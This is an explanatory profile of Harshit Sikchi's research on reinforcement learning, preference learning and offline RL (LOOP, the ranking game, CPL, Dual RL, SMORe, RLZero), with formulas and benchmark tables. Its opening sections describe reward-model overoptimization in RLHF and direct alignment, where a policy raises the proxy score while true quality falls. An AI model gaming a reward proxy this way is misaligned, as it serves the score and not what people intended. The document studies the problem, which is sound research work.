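# Harshit Sikchi on preference learning and reward overoptimization in direct alignment

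## Sikchi's career, the basic ideas, and his early work on planning (to 2021)

Harshit Sikchi is a researcher at OpenAI who works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, cite him mainly for a 2024 study, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Sikchi was the fourth of its eight authors. They found that language models trained directly on human preferences, with no separate model to score their answers, still get worse when training goes too far. By then he had co-written two papers on learning from rankings and preferences, but his research began with vehicles, robots and planning.

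According to his personal web page, Sikchi studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, where he led the perception and planning work of an autonomous vehicle laboratory. His bachelor's thesis was on safe reinforcement learning, which looks for ways to earn reward without breaking safety limits. He then did a master's at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 and 2020, in David Held's robotics laboratory. His PhD was at the University of Texas at Austin under Amy Zhang and Scott Niekum, who now directs a laboratory for safe and aligned learning at UMass Amherst. He interned at NVIDIA in 2022 and at Meta in 2023 and 2024 before joining OpenAI. The latest news on the page, from September 2025, is that a paper of his was accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Sikchi describes the aim of his research as "enabling agents to make the most of limited data",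 which fits his early papers well.

### Policies, rewards and preferences

A robot that carries coffee from a café's counter to its tables is always in some state (its position, the tilt of the tray, the people nearby). At each step it takes an action, such as a small change of speed or direction. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the action. The designer supplies a reward, a number for each step, such as 1 for a delivered cup, −1 for a spill and 0 for everything else. The robot has to maximize its return, which is the sum of all rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery three steps away counts for 0.9³, about 0.73. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. With an accurate value function, the robot could act well by always moving to the highest-valued state within reach.

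Rewards are hard to write down. The one above takes no account of frightened customers. One remedy is a demonstration: a person steers the robot through a good delivery and the robot learns to copy it. Another is a preference pair. A judge watches recordings of two deliveries, A and B, and marks the better one. To turn such marks into a reward, researchers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

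P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here r(A) is the total reward of delivery A, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the judge should pick A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every delivery's score leaves these probabilities the same.

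Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. First, engineers train a network, called the reward model, until this formula assigns high probability to the judges' choices. Then they train the policy by reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model. The procedure is the same for language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the judge compares two answers to one prompt instead of two deliveries.

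The reward model is only a stand-in for the judge, and its scores are least reliable for behaviour unlike anything the judge has seen. If training pushes hard enough, the score goes on rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is what Rafailov and colleagues mean by overoptimization. The usual brake is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this training:

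maximize: average reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ reference model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose the reference robot passes a pillar on the left half the time, and the trained robot does so 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if nothing had changed. A small β weakens the penalty and lets the policy move far from the reference.

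### The 2024 workshop on models of human feedback

The Bradley–Terry formula rests on the assumptions that one score explains every choice a judge makes and that errors depend only on the gap between two scores. Suppose half the café's customers want their coffee fast and half want it carried steadily. A single reward model fitted to all of them may predict an even split between a fast delivery and a steady one, as if customers found the choice close, even though each has a clear preference.

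Sikchi helped to organize a workshop on assumptions of this kind at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna on 26 July 2024. ICML lists the seven organizers as Thomas Kleine Buening, Sikchi, Christos Dimitrakakis, Scott Niekum, Constantin Rothkopf, Aadirupa Saha and Lirong Xia. In *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, they wrote that current approaches rest on "highly questionable assumptions" about what human feedback means, such as that people make decisions rationally and that the population is homogeneous. They wanted to bring machine learning researchers together with economists, behavioural psychologists and specialists in computational social choice (the study of how to combine many people's preferences). In the call for papers, which Sikchi posted as *CfP* in May 2024, the organizers asked how to model human feedback, how to learn from feedback that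 differs between people, and how to keep a system aligned when its model of people is wrong. All seven signed the call, so it is better evidence of a shared agenda than of Sikchi's own opinions. The overoptimization study was among the workshop's posters. Martin Urcelay, Carroll and colleagues organized a second edition in 2025, without Sikchi.

### Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning

Suppose the café now forbids further trials and hands over a log of past deliveries. Learning a policy from such a log alone is called offline reinforcement learning. If no robot in the log ever took a corner at full speed, that manoeuvre is out of distribution. The value function still assigns it a value, but the log has no data to correct that value if it is too high. A policy that chooses the actions with the highest estimated values will therefore tend to choose those that are overestimated.

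Errors in the value function also affect robots that can keep practising. Many of them learn off-policy. They store every step in a buffer, including steps that older versions of the policy took, and train two networks on this data: the value function and the actor, a policy trained to choose whatever the value function rates highest. The actor therefore inherits the value function's errors. At Carnegie Mellon, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020) proposed LOOP, a method that relies less on the value function, in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*. They presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2021. The conference's awards page includes the paper (CoRL, 2021), and Sikchi's publication list records it as a best paper finalist.

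LOOP adds a third network, a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. Before each move the robot uses this model to simulate many short sequences of H actions, and gives each sequence the score

r(0) + γ r(1) + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r(H−1) + γᴴ V(state after H steps)

With H = 3, the coffee robot adds up three predicted rewards and uses the value function V only to estimate the rewards after the third step. It takes the first action of the plan it chooses, then plans again. *Improving RL with lookahead* (Sikchi, 2022), a later plain-language account, explains why lookahead should help. The model gets dense supervision because every recorded step includes what happened next, while errors in value learning come from many sources and can compound. Sikchi also pointed out that a planner is easier to interpret than an actor network, and that engineers can impose new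 constraints on it after training.

The paper backs this with an error bound. Let v be the largest error of the value function in any state. For a robot that looks one step ahead with a perfect model, an older result by Singh and Yee limits the return it loses, compared with the best possible policy, to 2γv / (1 − γ). For H-step lookahead with a learned model, Sikchi and colleagues proved that

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γᴴ) × [C + p/2 + γᴴ v]

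where p is what the robot loses by searching imperfectly and C is the cost of errors in the model:

C = m × [Rmax × (sum of t γᵗ for t from 0 to H−1) + H γᴴ Vmax]

Here m is the model's largest error, measured as the total variation distance (from 0 to 1) between predicted and true next states, and Rmax and Vmax are the largest possible reward and value estimate. With γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the multiplier on v drops from 198 to about 65. But if Vmax is 100 times Rmax, as it is when the largest reward can arrive at every step, the multiplier on m is about 19,800 Rmax. If the value error is a tenth of Vmax, lookahead then improves the guarantee only if m stays below roughly 0.07, even with a perfect search. Sikchi and his coauthors conclude more generally that lookahead helps when value errors outweigh model errors, which they expect when data are scarce. Their proof also assumes that the robot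 completes all H actions before planning again, which LOOP does not do. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether lookahead helps in practice, which the experiments test.

Learning the value of the planner's behaviour would require running the slow planner inside every update of the value function. An earlier method, POLO, does this, and when Sikchi and his coauthors reimplemented it, it needed about 84 hours for 100,000 steps of a simulated running task, compared with 7 for LOOP. LOOP saves time by learning the value function for the fast actor, while the planner controls the robot and collects the data. If the actor and planner behave differently, the buffer fills with states and actions the actor would rarely reach, which can make value learning unstable. Sikchi and his coauthors called this problem "actor divergence".

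Their remedy, Actor Regularized Control, looks for the distribution over plans that has the highest expected score while its KL divergence from a prior stays within a limit. They build the prior partly from the actor. The solution has a simple form:

probability of a plan ∝ prior probability × exp(score / η)

The larger η is, the closer the planner stays to the prior and the less the score influences it. RLHF with a KL penalty has an optimal policy of the same form, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the score. LOOP approximates the solution by sampling. It draws 100 plans, scores them with an ensemble of five learned models, averages them with weights that grow exponentially with the score, and draws new plans around that average. In the online experiments, it does this for five rounds. Without the constraint, the planner and the actor diverged more, performance was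 worse, and training was sometimes unstable.

In simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks, LOOP needed considerably fewer trials to learn than Soft Actor-Critic, the off-policy algorithm that supplied its value function. It roughly matched MBPO, a strong method that uses a learned model to generate extra training data, on most locomotion tasks and beat it on two manipulation tasks. MBPO did better on a simulated humanoid. A planner with the same short horizon but no value function at the end of that horizon did poorly.

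For safety tasks, LOOP's planner considered only plans whose predicted cost stayed under a limit in every model of the ensemble. On two navigation tasks with obstacles, this version earned more reward than three established safe-learning methods and needed orders of magnitude fewer trials. The comparison is slightly inexact because LOOP limits cost within its planning horizon, while the other methods limit it over the whole run. Sikchi and his coauthors set the other methods' limit to LOOP's final cost. In another test, a simulated radio-controlled car had to circle at speed without leaving the track. LOOP learned to drift safely, while planners without a value function never learned to drift.

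For the offline tests, Sikchi and his coauthors took value functions from two existing offline algorithms, CRR and PLAS, and added LOOP's planner only when the robot acted. Over twelve standard datasets of simulated walking and running, scores rose by an average of 15.91% over CRR and 29.49% over PLAS. These averages overstate the typical gain, since the medians are only about 5% for CRR and 6% for PLAS. On one dataset, PLAS went from 0.89 to 2.83 points on a scale where an expert scores 100, which counts as a gain of 218%. Without that dataset, the PLAS average falls to about 12%. The researchers also tuned four planner settings separately for each dataset, so the many gains of around 1% mean little. Some gains were large, however. On the medium-quality data for a one-legged hopping robot, CRR rose from 65.73 to 85.83.

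These scores depended on keeping the planner very close to the actor, with a prior built from the actor alone and a single round of sampling. In an appendix, the authors tried the offline tasks with the looser settings of their online experiments, five rounds and only a 5% share for the actor in the prior. The scores with CRR on the medium-quality data were:

| Simulated robot | CRR alone | With LOOP, loose settings | With LOOP, close to the actor |
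|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 65.73 | 15.02 | 85.83 |
| Half-cheetah | 41.14 | 3.09 | 41.54 |
| Walker | 69.98 | 6.02 | 79.18 |

The policy performed much worse when the planner ran more rounds of search with a looser prior. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that the looser planner may pick plans leading to out-of-distribution states whose value the network overestimates. They did not test this directly, and they changed the number of rounds and the prior together, so the two effects cannot be separated. Most offline scores improved when they subtracted from each plan's score a penalty for disagreement among the five models, which gives their explanation some support. On hopper data that mixed medium and expert runs, the score with PLAS rose from 98.87 to 114.32.

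A planner constrained to stay near the actor cannot improve on it by much. In 2022 Sikchi listed how to reduce actor divergence without this constraint as an open question, and suggested offline reinforcement learning as a possible direction.

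## Learning from rankings and preferences (2022 to 2023)

LOOP works only when someone has already specified a reward. During his PhD, Sikchi turned to tasks without one, where the robot has to use demonstrations or comparisons to infer what people want.

### The ranking game

No number of expert demonstrations would show the coffee robot whether spilling half a cup is better or worse than never leaving the counter, because an expert does neither. Preference pairs provide this information, but inferring a complicated reward from them alone takes a great many pairs. In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to learn from both demonstrations and preferences. Some earlier methods had combined the two, but they needed a person available to compare behaviours during training.

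The method is a game between a reward network and a policy, which are trained in turns. The reward network receives ranked pairs of behaviours and learns to give the higher-ranked one more reward on average. The policy learns to earn as much of that reward as possible by acting in the environment. Each round automatically produces one ranking, because the expert's behaviour ranks above the current policy's. Engineers can add rankings of mediocre behaviours from people or from old data.

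Many older imitation methods fit this description too. Their reward network looks for the reward under which the expert beats the policy by the widest margin, an objective with no place for a ranking of two mediocre behaviours. Sikchi and colleagues replaced it with a loss that sets a fixed target:

L_k = average of R² over the lower-ranked behaviour + average of (R − k)² over the higher-ranked behaviour

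Here R is the learned reward and k is a number the engineer chooses. The loss pulls the reward towards 0 wherever the lower-ranked behaviour goes and towards k wherever the higher-ranked one goes. Where both go, the best compromise is k times the higher-ranked behaviour's share of the visits. Suppose k = 1, and the expert spends 8% of its time beside the tables while the robot spends 2% there. The reward beside the tables becomes 0.8. At the counter, where the figures are the other way round, it becomes 0.2, so the robot gains by moving to the tables. Once it behaves exactly like the expert, the reward is 0.5 everywhere and it has nothing more to gain. (IPO, a later method for language models, also trains towards a fixed margin.)

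The paper's main theorem limits how much worse than the expert the policy can be when the game reaches equilibrium. It assumes that the policy comes within ε_π of the best possible return under the learned reward, that the reward network's error on new data is at most 2Rmax²ε_r, and that the network is able to represent the expert's true reward. Then

return lost against the expert ≤ 4Rᴱ / (1 − γ) × √( [(1 − γ) ε_π + 4 Rmax √ε_r] / k )

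where Rᴱ is the largest value of the true reward and Rmax the largest value of the learned one. If both errors vanish, the policy does as well as the expert under a reward it never saw. The bound is loose, though. With γ = 0.99, k and both maximum rewards equal to 1, and a perfect policy search, an ε_r of one in a million still allows a loss of 25 out of a possible return of 100. Because ε_r enters through a fourth root, halving that figure takes a sixteenfold cut in ε_r. The theorem also describes an equilibrium without showing that training will reach it.

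Adding rankings can shrink the actual gap between the policy's reward and the expert's below k, which weakens the guarantee. Sikchi and colleagues expected informative rankings to compensate by making the policy's search easier, and they saw no loss of final performance in their experiments. They also generated rankings automatically by blending a policy trajectory with an expert trajectory. A blend three quarters of the way to the expert gets a target of 0.75k. The blends make the learned reward smoother and therefore easier to optimize, but their ranking is guaranteed to match the true order only if the true reward is linear in the robot's observations.

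The game has two versions. In PAL ("policy as leader"), the reward network trains almost to convergence on the current policy's behaviour before the policy takes a few training steps. In RAL ("reward as leader"), the reward changes slowly and has to fit the rankings of all past policies. When the researchers changed a simulated hopper's task to hopping backwards midway through training, PAL adapted faster because RAL first had to unlearn what it had learned from past policies. When they made the hopper 20% heavier instead, RAL recovered faster.

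In the main experiments, each method got a single expert trajectory, containing the expert's states but not its actions, and then practised for 2 million steps in the MuJoCo physics simulator. On a scale where the expert scores 100, the two versions and the two strongest older methods finished as follows:

| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPOLO | 89.6 | 88.9 | 79.2 | 93.4 | 24.9 |
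| f-IRL | 97.5 | 96.1 | 101.2 | 71.2 | 77.9 |
| Ranking game, PAL | 87.1 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 98.9 | 96.8 |
| Ranking game, RAL | 99.3 | 101.1 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 94.5 |

The advantage is clearest on the humanoid, whose state has 376 dimensions. f-IRL did best on the walker, and PAL's hopper results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16. Both versions also needed far fewer practice steps than OPOLO. None of these runs used external rankings, so they support the new loss and the automatic blends but don't show whether preferences help.

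Sikchi and colleagues also tested the ranking game on two harder tasks, turning a pen to a given orientation with a simulated hand and opening a door with a gripper. Every method that learned from the expert's states alone failed, including the ranking game with automatic rankings, and the older methods still failed with more expert data. The researchers then added rankings of ten trajectories sampled from the practice runs of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. With these, the ranking game solved both tasks. T-REX, an older method that learns a reward from rankings offline, did not get close to the expert's performance, so the rankings were not enough without the game.

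However, the rankings came from the tasks' true reward function, which a designer lacks in practice, and people would rank less reliably. On the door task, the method withstood 60% noise in the rankings, but the paper lists noisy preferences as a limitation because the method has no mechanism for handling them. The learned rewards were also not robust enough to reuse for training another agent.

### Judging by regret

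The ranking game still needs a reward network and reinforcement learning with fresh trials. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced CPL, a method that needs neither. Joey Hejna of Stanford led the project. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Sikchi contributed to the theory and experiment design and ran experiments. CPL is based on a different interpretation of what a preference means.

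The usual formula scores a segment, a short recorded stretch of behaviour, by the rewards within it. Suppose the coffee robot earns 1 on reaching a table three steps away and nothing before that, with γ = 0.9. A judge compares one step towards the table with one step away from it. Both earn 0, so the formula predicts that the judge is equally likely to choose either, although almost anyone would pick the step towards the table.

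Regret is how much expected return an action loses compared with acting optimally. From three steps away, the most the robot can get is 0.9² = 0.81. A step towards the table leaves that maximum unchanged, so it has no regret. After a step away, the robot needs four more steps, so the best return falls to 0.9⁴, about 0.656, and the regret is about 0.154. If negative regret replaces summed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, the judge should prefer the step towards the table 54% of the time. If arriving is worth 10 instead of 1, the figure rises to 82%.

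The evidence that people judge this way comes from a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues. W. Bradley Knox and Scott Niekum worked on both that study and CPL. The goal example shows that summed reward can't fully explain how people judge short segments. It doesn't show that regret is the right replacement, since any score that increases with visible progress would explain the example equally well.

### Fitting the policy directly

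Negative regret is also called the optimal advantage, written A*(s, a) for action a in state s. A valid advantage function must satisfy a constraint in every state, and this is very hard to impose on a large network when actions are continuous. That makes it difficult to train such a network to predict A* from preferences and then extract a policy from it.

Hejna and colleagues got round this with maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. At each step it receives r − α log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability its policy gives to the action and α sets the size of the bonus. Under this objective, a known result links the optimal policy to the optimal advantage:

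π*(a|s) = exp(A*(s, a) / α), and therefore A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

It was Rafailov who proposed using this link. A policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so the constraint on the advantages holds automatically. Putting the right-hand side into the regret formula gives

P(judge prefers segment 1 to segment 2) = σ(S₁ − S₂), where S = sum of γᵗ α log π(aₜ|sₜ) over the segment

and the loss for one preference pair is −log σ(S⁺ − S⁻), with S⁺ for the preferred segment and S⁻ for the rejected one. The reward has dropped out, and only the policy is left to train. In the main experiments, log π(a|s) was simply minus the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Training therefore draws the policy towards the actions in preferred segments and away from those in rejected segments.

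CPL provably recovers the optimal policy, given unlimited preferences that follow the regret formula and a flexible enough network. DPO, the best-known direct alignment algorithm for language models, is the special case of CPL in which the two segments being compared are each a single step and start from the same state.

Real datasets are small, and then the loss has a weakness. It depends only on the gap between S⁺ and S⁻, so many policies share the same loss, including some that favour actions nobody recorded. The remedy, which the researchers adapted from earlier work, multiplies the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

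loss = −log σ(S⁺ − λS⁻)

Suppose one policy gives a preferred segment a score of −1 and a rejected segment −2, while another gives them −5 and −6. The gap is 1 in both cases, so without λ both policies have a loss of about 0.31. With λ = 0.5, the value the researchers mostly used, the losses are 0.69 and 2.13. The second policy's loss is higher because it gives both recorded segments a low probability, so training moves it back towards actions in the data. In the offline tests of LOOP, a strong prior on the actor served the same purpose.

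### How well CPL worked

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs actions such as opening doors and drawers and pressing buttons. For each task, they trained a policy to a success rate of very roughly 50% (from 16% for the button task to 60% for the drawer task), recorded 2,500 episodes and cut segments of 64 steps from them.

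A program generated the preferences using estimates of each segment's negative regret. To make these estimates, the researchers trained an expert policy to 100% success and used its value function. They added the reward earned in the segment to the discounted value at the end, then subtracted the value at the start. For the step away from the table, this gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or −0.154 as before. In the dense datasets, the program compared every pair among 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million pairs. In the sparse ones, it made 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments. Some policies received the simulator's own measurements (its state) as input, and others received camera images.

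The main rival was P-IQL, which learns a reward from the preferences and then a policy by offline reinforcement learning. A simpler one, supervised fine-tuning, imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones. Averaged over the six tasks, the success rates in percent were:

| Data | Fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| State, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
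| Images, dense | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Images, sparse | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

With dense comparisons of states, CPL beat P-IQL on all six tasks, with the largest margin, 12.5 points, on opening a drawer. With sparse comparisons of images, it was ahead on two tasks and slightly behind on four. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, averaged about 60% on the state data even with 3.84 million extra steps of practice. CPL also did better than imitating the best 5% or 10% of the recorded episodes, so it improved on its data instead of just filtering it. On images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for P-IQL.

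The labels followed the same regret model that CPL assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that this should also help P-IQL, because the reward it learns then approximates the optimal advantage. That advantage has the same optimal policy as the true reward and gives useful feedback at every step. This makes the comparison of training methods fairly sound, but it can't show how people judge behavior. The scores are also the peaks of averaged learning curves, which assumes that an engineer can tell when to stop training. The paper acknowledges that supervised methods like CPL easily overfit.

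For a test with human judges, the researchers used existing preferences about simulated walking and hopping. They had 100 preferences for each dataset that mixed medium and expert runs, and 500 for each that replayed an agent's training. This was too few for CPL on its own, so they first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments the judge would prefer, and used its predictions to label many more pairs. Preference Transformer, the third method here, learns a reward with a transformer network and then applies offline reinforcement learning.

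| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL clearly won on a hopper dataset but lost badly on walker replay. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walker replay preferences may not follow regret, because one person supplied them using rules planned in advance. That may be right, but the same doubt would also apply to the good hopper result, and the extra prediction network makes it hard to attribute either result to the regret model.

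### Tests of CPL in 2025 and 2026

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object to CPL's definition of regret. CPL uses the optimal advantage, which measures how much return an action loses if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. Suppose the coffee robot takes one step towards the table and then wanders off, as its policy usually does. CPL assigns no regret to that first step. Cho and colleagues count the wandering too, by comparing the best possible return with the expected return of the policy that produced the data. They proved that the two measures differ by α times the discounted sum of the KL divergences between that policy and the optimal one over the later steps. Their method, PPL, adds an estimate of this term to CPL's loss, which requires knowing or guessing which policy produced each segment.

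On six MetaWorld tasks with dense comparisons, data that mixed policies with 20% and 50% success gave CPL an average of 34%, against 43% for fine-tuning, 52% for P-IQL and 57% for PPL. These averages support the objection less than they seem to, because CPL also trailed fine-tuning on unmixed data, 51% to 58%. Mixing the policies lowered both methods' averages by about 16 points, so it did not hurt CPL more than it hurt plain imitation. Cho and colleagues also say that their labels may be noisier than those in the CPL paper, since they skipped a step that made the expert's value estimates more accurate. Better evidence for their view comes from a version of PPL that relied on a guess at the policy behind each segment. It did nearly as well as the full method on unmixed data and much worse on mixed data.

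*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) retested CPL on ten MetaWorld tasks, with far fewer preferences and with data from four policies of different quality per task. With 50 preferences, CPL averaged 42.9%, below the 46.2% of behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. With 500, it reached 67.6%, above cloning at 57.3% but below P-IQL at 70.7%. The retest kept the settings that Hejna and colleagues recommend, which they had tuned on 10,000 comparisons, so using only 50 was a severe test.

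PAWS, their own method, reached 78% with 500 preferences. It also assumes that people judge by regret, but it learns a separate advantage network. It then imitates whole segments, weighting each exponentially by its total advantage, much as LOOP weighted its plans. Its lead is therefore evidence against fitting the policy directly, at least when preferences are few, but not against the regret model.

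Taranovic and colleagues also asked ten people to make 50 comparisons each on two of the tasks, and trained each method once on each person's answers. On the button-pressing task, CPL succeeded 47.5% of the time and cloning 44.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. On the door-opening task, CPL succeeded 55.6% of the time, cloning 73.6% and the better version of PAWS 86.0%.

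## Learning from recorded data and producing behaviour on request (2023 to 2026)

LOOP did badly on recorded data when its planner's actions differed greatly from the actor's. From 2023, Sikchi worked on the underlying problem, which affects every method that estimates values offline.

No robot in the café's log ever took the corner at full speed. Suppose the value network correctly values slowing down there at 0.6. Full speed would spill the coffee and is worth only 0.1, but the network estimates 0.9, so the policy chooses it. The error also spreads to earlier states, because the network learns the value of a state from the highest-valued action in the next one. With γ = 0.9 and no reward in between, the state before the corner gets 0.81 instead of 0.54. Even if the network's estimates are too low as often as too high, the policy favours actions whose estimates are too high. A robot that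 can practise will spill some coffee and correct its estimate, but one that learns only from the log has no way to do so.

### Dual RL

In *Dual RL* (2023), an ICLR 2024 spotlight paper, Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues looked for a common structure behind the existing remedies. They built on an old reformulation in which one chooses a visitation distribution d(s, a) instead of a policy. The distribution gives the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the robot spends taking action a in state s. The return is then proportional to the average reward under d, and the corresponding policy takes each action a in state s with probability proportional to d(s, a).

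Not every d is possible, since a robot can't spend a third of its time at the tables without travelling there. For every state s,

time spent in s = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ × (flow into s from all states and actions)

where d₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. These constraints are linear in d. Offline, the problem becomes

maximize over d: average of r(s, a) under d − α D_f(d ‖ dᴼ)

Here dᴼ is the visitation distribution of the recorded data, D_f is an f-divergence (a family of measures that includes KL divergence), and α controls how strongly the objective penalizes departing from the data. RLHF's objective has the same form, with a reference model in place of the dataset.

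Every such problem has a dual, a second problem with the same solution in which each constraint turns into a variable. In the version called dual-V, there is one variable V(s) per state, which acts as a value function:

minimize over V: (1 − γ) × average of V(s) over starting states + α × average of f*( [r(s, a) + γ V(s′) − V(s)] / α ) over recorded data

V(s′) is the expected value of the next state, and f* is a function derived from f (its convex conjugate, adjusted so that no share of time is negative). The term in square brackets measures how much better the recorded action turned out than V(s) predicts. The first average pulls V down, while the second penalizes setting V below what recorded actions achieve. The problem no longer has constraints. Both averages use only starting states and recorded steps, so the full-speed corner never enters the calculation.

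Ofir Nachum and Bo Dai had set out this framework in 2020. Sikchi and colleagues showed that more than a dozen algorithms, many derived in different ways, are instances of it. One is OPOLO, a rival of the ranking game. Another is XQL, an offline method whose developers credited its success to a better statistical model of value errors. In the dual framework, XQL is the case where f* is an exponential function. This also explains why its training was unstable, since a gap of 10 in the bracket, with α = 1, gives a loss of about 22,000.

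Their replacement, f-DVL, uses divergences with milder functions. The same gap costs 10 with total variation and 35 with the χ² divergence. A setting λ determines how optimistic V is. With total variation and λ = 0.9, V(s) settles where about one recorded action in nine is better. As λ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action. Averaged by type of task, the scores on the D4RL benchmark were:

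| Tasks | IQL | XQL | f-DVL, χ² | f-DVL, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (9) | 77.0 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 77.6 |
| Ant in a maze (6) | 63.0 | 28.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 |
| Kitchen manipulation (3) | 53.3 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 61.3 |

XQL's developers had reported its best average score during training, so Sikchi and colleagues reran it and used the score at the end of training. f-DVL's new losses fixed the instability and roughly doubled XQL's maze scores, though IQL, an older algorithm, still scored higher there.

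The framework also exposed a weakness in imitation methods that learn from a few expert demonstrations and a large dataset of mediocre behaviour. Many of these methods train a classifier to tell the two apart and turn its output into a reward, the logarithm of the ratio between how often a place appears in the expert's behaviour and how often it appears in the dataset. If the expert stops at a table that never appears in the dataset, this ratio is infinite. The dataset therefore has to cover everything the expert does, and where it has few examples, the classifier's errors carry over into the policy.

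ReCOIL, the second new method in *Dual RL*, compares two mixtures instead:

β × policy + (1 − β) × log, and β × expert + (1 − β) × log

Both mixtures contain the same share of logged data, so they are equal only when the policy visits what the expert visits. The dual of this problem needs samples from the demonstrations and the logged data, but not the ratio between them, so the classifier is no longer needed. The network learns a score that is high for the expert's actions, low for the policy's own, and consistent from one step to the next. Through this consistency, the robot learns how to get back on course after a mistake.

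Each method in the tests got one expert demonstration and a mixed dataset. When the dataset combined a million steps of mostly random behaviour with 30 expert runs, ReCOIL scored 76.9 on the half-cheetah. The expert scored 88.8, and no other method reached 3. On the walker, SMODICE, which uses a classifier, beat ReCOIL by 107.2 to 83.2. On four tasks with a simulated hand, ReCOIL's lead over plain imitation of the whole dataset depended on the data. ReCOIL averaged 90.2 against 10.0 with data from a policy trained to copy people, and 106.4 against 99.6 with recordings of people themselves.

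### Reaching any goal

A café robot should be able to go to any table, not just the one in a demonstration. *Score Models for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Sikchi, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) applied the mixture idea to this problem. Its method, SMORe, replaces the expert with the recorded transitions that arrive at a goal, then matches a mixture of the policy and the data to a mixture of these transitions and the data. No policy can match these transitions exactly, because a robot has to travel before it arrives, but the researchers proved that a better match raises a lower bound on the usual objective of reaching goals while keeping behaviour varied.

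SMORe can also learn from failed runs. A delivery meant for table 4 that ended at table 7 is a good example of how to reach table 7, so SMORe relabels it with table 7 as the goal. From this data it learns a score for each combination of state, action and goal. Training lowers the scores of actions the current policy would choose, raises those of transitions that reach the goal, and keeps scores consistent from one step to the next. The scores don't have to be probabilities, which are harder to learn.

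On twelve simulated tasks with arms, hands and running robots, SMORe had the highest return on eleven, and its lead was statistically significant on ten. Sikchi and colleagues also compared SMORe with GoFAR, a similar method that relies on a classifier, as they reduced the share of expert data. When they cut it from 5% to 1%, SMORe's average return over seven tasks fell by 16%, from 25.98 to 21.81, and GoFAR's fell by 36%, from 16.18 to 10.33. This fits their view that classifier errors accumulate when coverage is poor, although the methods also differ in other ways. In a test with camera images, the dataset showed simple actions such as picking up objects and pushing drawers, but never the combined tasks used in the test. SMORe matched or beat the other methods on every combined task.

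### From a text prompt to a policy

*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) defines a behavioral foundation model as one that trains on transitions without rewards and can then produce a nearly optimal policy for a large class of rewards, with no further learning or planning.

Such a model describes each state by a list of features, φ(s), and each task by a list of weights, z. One policy network takes z as an input and is trained to maximize the reward φ(s)·z. Suppose a café robot's model has two features, "cup delivered" and "too close to a customer". To reward deliveries and penalize crowding, z might be (1, −0.5). The model also predicts the discounted sum of each feature after each action. If these sums are 0.8 and 0.4 for a route through the crowd and 0.7 and 0 for a detour, the routes are worth 0.6 and 0.7, so the robot takes the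 detour. Given a new reward function, the model uses least squares to find the z that best reproduces the reward on recorded states.

This still requires someone to write a reward. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, replaced it with a sentence. NeurIPS published the paper in 2025. The method has three steps:

1. *Imagine.* A video model turns a prompt such as "do lunges" into a short clip. It trained on the agent's own recorded frames without captions, and an existing model that links videos to text supplies the connection to language.
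2. *Project.* Generated frames may be blurry or show impossible poses. For each one, an image-matching model finds the most similar real observation in the agent's data, using several consecutive frames to capture movement.
3. *Imitate.* The program averages features over the retrieved states to get z, and the foundation model supplies the policy. This takes no training at all.

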